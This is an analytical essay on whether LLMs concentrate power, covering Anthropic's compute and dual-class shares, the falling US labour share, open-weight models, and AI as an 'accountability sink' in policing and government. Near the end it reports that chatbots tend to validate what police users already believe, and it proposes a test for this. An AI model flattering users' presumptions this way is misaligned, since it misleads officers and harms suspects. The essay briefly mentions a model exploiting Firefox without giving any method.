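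Their success would be much harder to repeat now. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put the company's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. The top developers still don't use most of the world's AI capacity, according to Epoch AI, but they may take a much larger share within a few years.

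Some of this concentration is older than LLMs. In *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, the sociologist Gina Neff (2025) says that two American companies control 55% of the world's cloud computing. Neff traces Amazon's position to its decision to sell computing infrastructure to other businesses when it was still mainly a retailer, and concludes that AI turns early success in one market into power over the next. The eight-point rise since early 2024 is better evidence for this than the 71% itself, because the same companies already owned many computers when ChatGPT appeared.

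### Votes inside Anthropic

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows how few people can control a leading developer. The company's October 2026 filing creates five classes of share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each but can never hold more than 49.9% of the total vote. A single Class F share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1% on almost every matter.

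If every Class A holder voted for a proposal and the founders' company voted against it, the proposal would fail by 50.1% to 49.9%. In the filing, Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

The founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. The terms of the Class F share weaken their control in only two cases. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share follows the split among the public's votes, and it disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

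The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees, elects a majority of Anthropic's board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On this reading, the trust will run the company only after enough founders have left.

This is strong evidence that a few people control one important developer, but weaker evidence that LLMs put them in control. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, and founders of social networks used the same device long before chatbots. The difference is in what founders now control. A founder who can outvote everyone at an LLM developer may influence how a benefit office words its refusals, which a founder with the same voting power at an accounting software company cannot do.

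Different kinds of control need separate evidence, as the cases of Amazon and Google show. Both own chips that Anthropic depends on, so they can put pressure on it as suppliers. But their Class N shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, and the founders decide how to respond to that pressure. Giving Class A holders more votes would spread control among investors, but the claimant would still have no vote.

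### Workers' share of income

Workers in the United States are receiving a smaller share of what the economy produces, as one might expect if LLMs had moved power from workers to employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half in records going back to 1929. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show a fall from one quarter to the next.

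The timing counts against LLMs as the main cause of the fall in labour's share of US national income. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in November that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. The share is now about seven points below the bottom of the post-war range, and three to six of those points were lost before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

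LLMs could in principle explain the remaining few points, but there are other possible causes. The economist Gregory Daco attributes the recent growth in productivity to a decade of ordinary automation, restraint in hiring and capital spending. He told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, that new technologies tend to benefit large firms first, as the railways and the early internet did. In the 1990s, cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose, though Roytburg warns that AI may not follow the same path.

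Workers' share of income can fall even as their pay rises. If a firm's income grows from 100 to 150 while its wage bill grows from 60 to 75, the workers' share drops from 60% to 50% even though they earn a quarter more. But Daco estimates that pay in the second quarter of 2026 was flat or slightly down after inflation.

To find out what LLMs contributed, researchers would have to compare similar workplaces that adopted them at different times. If the share fell just as much in offices without LLMs, something else was responsible. Researchers would also need to measure workers' control over their work as well as their pay, because national income statistics don't record that control. A caseworker might earn the same salary after her office adopts an LLM but spend her day approving drafts, with no time to look into a one-off payment.

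In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Barr asked whether AI will give more people access to valuable skills or reinforce the advantages of a few. Gains for less skilled workers can still centralise power if they weaken workers' bargaining position. Suppose an LLM lets a new caseworker handle nine claims a day instead of six, while an experienced colleague stays at ten. The office can now replace the experienced caseworker more cheaply, so she is in a weaker position to refuse a harsh new rule. It can replace the new caseworker just as easily.

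Small organisations are a better candidate, because they can turn extra output into influence of their own. If the tenants' charity has two advisers who can each write five appeals a week, an LLM that doubles their pace gives ten more claimants a week a chance of winning. This helps only if the office can't also double its refusals or the obstacles to appealing. Ace Parsi's campaign in West Virginia had the same problem, since a richer opponent could buy the technology too.

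### Tanks or muskets

George Orwell argued that weapons that are expensive and difficult to make, such as tanks, favour despots because only a powerful state can have many of them, while simple weapons such as muskets favour ordinary people because rebels can own them. Jay Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, applies this distinction to LLMs in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*. He recalls that ChatGPT looked to him very much like a tank when it appeared. By August 2025 he had become more hopeful, because more companies could build models and some useful ones ran on local machines.

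Stanley suggests watching how much it costs to train the models people want, whether people can run them on their own hardware, and how healthy open models and research are. Anthropic's spending shows that the very best models are plainly expensive enough to train that they favour centralised power.

Open-weight models are the best evidence against centralisation, because anyone can download one and its developer can't take it back. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that since January they had trailed the best closed models by about four months on an index that combines many tests. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) found that the leading open-weight model on a similar index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* had named six key companies in the market, all American. An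 all-American list now leaves out the developers of some of the strongest models that people can run themselves.

How much a four-month lag matters depends on the task. A benefit office could have used much older models to draft its refusals, so having the newest model gives a developer little power over it. The lag matters more to a company whose rivals are using the newest model for research. The rapid spread of abilities can also be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Only a few organisations used to have this sort of power, and spreading it makes Firefox's 200 million users less safe.

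Cheaper models can also be worse. Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. "Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights" (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Ergo therefore failed more than twice as often. It may still be good value for a small firm that can check the results automatically, because the firm can afford ten attempts for the price of one. The tenants' charity would benefit less, because an adviser has to read every draft.

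An organisation may also be allowed to download a model but lack the hardware to run it. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, in October ("Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model", The Next Web, October 2026). If each parameter takes one byte, the model fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the charity would need 13 of them just to hold the parameters. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce this to seven. Few charities own seven H100s, and many would end up renting them from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

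Renting is still better than relying on one supplier. The charity could move the same model to another cloud company if the first raised its prices, and it could keep using a version that worked after the developer had moved on to newer ones. The developer also could not cut the charity off. Stanley fears that a small group of AI companies might do this to users they dislike, as credit card companies have done to some businesses.

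Developers of open-weight models still influence what those models can do. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (The Next Web, October 2026). Someone with the weights can train the model further to undo a choice like this, but they have to notice it first. A gap in what a model says about Tiananmen Square or tenants' rights may be harder to notice than a low test score.

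Orwell's comparison assumes that making a weapon and using it involve similar obstacles, but LLMs are much harder to make than to use. Training a leading model takes the resources of a very large company, while using a slightly older one takes a rented computer and somebody who knows how to set it up. If the large companies stopped publishing weights, users would keep the models they had already downloaded but fall further behind each month. Wide access to recent models, which is what makes LLMs resemble muskets, therefore depends on the continued generosity or commercial interest of those companies.

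Stanley also points out that societies can change a technology's effects. Broadcast television suits a despot, but laws on independence and free speech can restrain whoever controls the transmitter. Photocopiers help dissidents until manufacturers make them leave a hidden mark on every page. A benefit office with its own copy of an open-weight model could use it to treat claimants as harshly as before, and only a rule about appeals would prevent that.

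### AI as the reason for a decision

The AI Now Institute says that technology leaders are rewriting the foundations of society "using AI as the justification". It gives the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) as an example and also mentions MyCity, a New York City project that spent millions of dollars on AI and, in the institute's view, delivered little. MyCity may show that officials waste money on AI, but evidence that they use AI as a justification would have to include a decision they defended by citing AI.

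A closer case is DOGE, where an engineer used an LLM to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without, as ProPublica reported in June 2025. The model marked more than 2,000. It misread many, and valued more than a thousand at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer told ProPublica that he wouldn't recommend simply acting on his program's output.

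This case shows officials using an LLM to help choose what to cut. It is weaker evidence that they used the LLM to justify the cuts, because a justification has to be offered to somebody, and the public learnt about the tool from journalists. Officials also wanted to cut contracts before they used the model. It gave DOGE a list, much as the benefit office's model supplies wording after the caseworker has typed "refuse".

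Employers have been more open about their reasons. In September 2025 CNBC reported that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, had said he cut its customer-support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were doing much of the work. These agents run on LLMs, so this is a clear case of an employer using LLMs to justify a decision. The reason may have been true, but Salesforce also sells such agents, so Benioff's explanation advertised its products. The explanation was probably true if customers got equally good answers afterwards and the company didn't hire people elsewhere to do the same job. If service got much worse, Benioff may have cited AI because it sounded more respectable than saving money.

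The most serious harm in these examples involved face-recognition software, not a language model. On 14 July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, after the software picked her out as a likely match. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she remained in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. The law professor Jeffrey Vagle describes the responses in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*. The software's maker said that trained officers should have confirmed the match independently. The police in West Fargo admitted "a few errors", including relying on AI tools used by a partner agency, but didn't apologise to Lipps.

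Vagle argues that treating AI as if it could be responsible for its answers turns it into an "accountability sink". Dan Davies, a British economist, developed this idea in his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). An organisation creates a sink when it hands a decision to a rule or a system and forbids the staff who deal with the public to depart from it. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and its policy rules out hotel vouchers. A passenger can complain to the clerk, but the clerk has no power to issue one. The managers who wrote the policy could, but they never meet the passenger, and her complaint doesn't reach them.

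An accountability sink differs from Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest employee takes the blame. The airline's clerk can truthfully say that the decision wasn't hers, but a caseworker who is officially free to overrule the LLM can't say that. An organisation can use either arrangement to protect itself. Telling them apart requires knowing what the caseworker is allowed to change and how much time she has to do it.

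Sinks also vary in how much feedback they block. If 500 claimants complain about one-off payments and each gets a polite reply, while the model's standing instructions stay the same, the complaints have gone into a sink. That isn't the case if someone has to report the number of complaints to a director, who must then defend the instructions or change them. The West Fargo police chief changed the department's policies on AI after the Lipps case, so some of the feedback had an effect, but only after Lipps had spent five months in jail.

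None of this requires an LLM, or even a computer, as the airline's policy shows. The Stanford Social Innovation Review expects AI to produce more of Davies's sinks when its owners consider only what they can price, but a printed manual can also produce them. LLMs may add a tendency to agree with their users. Vagle notes that police forces are starting to use them to write reports and answer officers' legal questions, and cites research showing that chatbots tend to validate what their users already believe. An officer's question to an LLM can often reveal which suspect the officer hopes to arrest, which face-recognition software has no way to detect.

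A researcher could measure this by giving a model the same 100 case files twice, first asking "Why do we have grounds to arrest this person?" and then "Why don't we have grounds?" If the model found grounds in 90 files when asked the first way and in 30 when asked the second, then in at least 60 files its answer depended on the officer's wording, and an officer could not cite those answers in court as independent support for an arrest.

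### Whether anyone can measure a "main effect"

To claim that LLMs have affected power, one has to say what would have happened without them, and there is more than one answer. In the invented example below, the benefit office wrongly refuses 100 people under each arrangement, and we know how many eventually get the decision reversed.

| How the office produces its letters | Wrong refusals reversed |
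|---|---|
| Caseworkers write them | 20 |
| A mail-merge template | 12 |
| The LLM, as the office uses it now | 10 |
| The same LLM, with a named official who must answer challenges | 18 |

Ten more people lose their money with the LLM than with caseworkers, and two more than with the template. A critic could accurately quote the first figure and a software company the second. Comparing the LLM's result with the last row, which uses the same model, shows that eight of those ten people lose out because of how the office has arranged things. Much of what critics attribute to LLMs may also come from such arrangements, which are the part a legislator can most easily change.

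Researchers could obtain such figures for a single office by introducing the LLM in a random half of a ministry's branches. They can't do this for chip ownership or the national labour share, because there is only one world economy and LLMs are already in it. The best substitute is to look for places or industries that adopted LLMs late for some unrelated reason, such as a delayed contract. Researchers could learn from these cases how LLMs affect a group of workers, but they would learn little about what Amazon or Google would own today if LLMs had never been invented.

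Even if we knew every effect of the office's LLM, to call one the "main" effect we would have to decide whether losing ten reversals matters more than faster decisions for everybody else. The two have no common unit, but we could compare them by asking claimants how much longer they would wait to have a person who could change the decision. If the LLM saves four days and most claimants would wait an extra ten, then by their own judgement the loss of control is the larger effect, but if they would wait only an extra two, the time saved is larger.

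The office's managers would probably answer differently, as would claimants who have never had a refusal, so any ranking of the effects depends on whose preferences it uses. A ranking for the whole technology would also have to include software, scientific discoveries and conversations that talk people out of conspiracy theories, and nobody has a defensible way of adding these up. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the claim that control over computing and over at least one leading developer is highly concentrated. It doesn't establish that centralising power is the main effect of LLMs, and more data on chips and shares wouldn't either.
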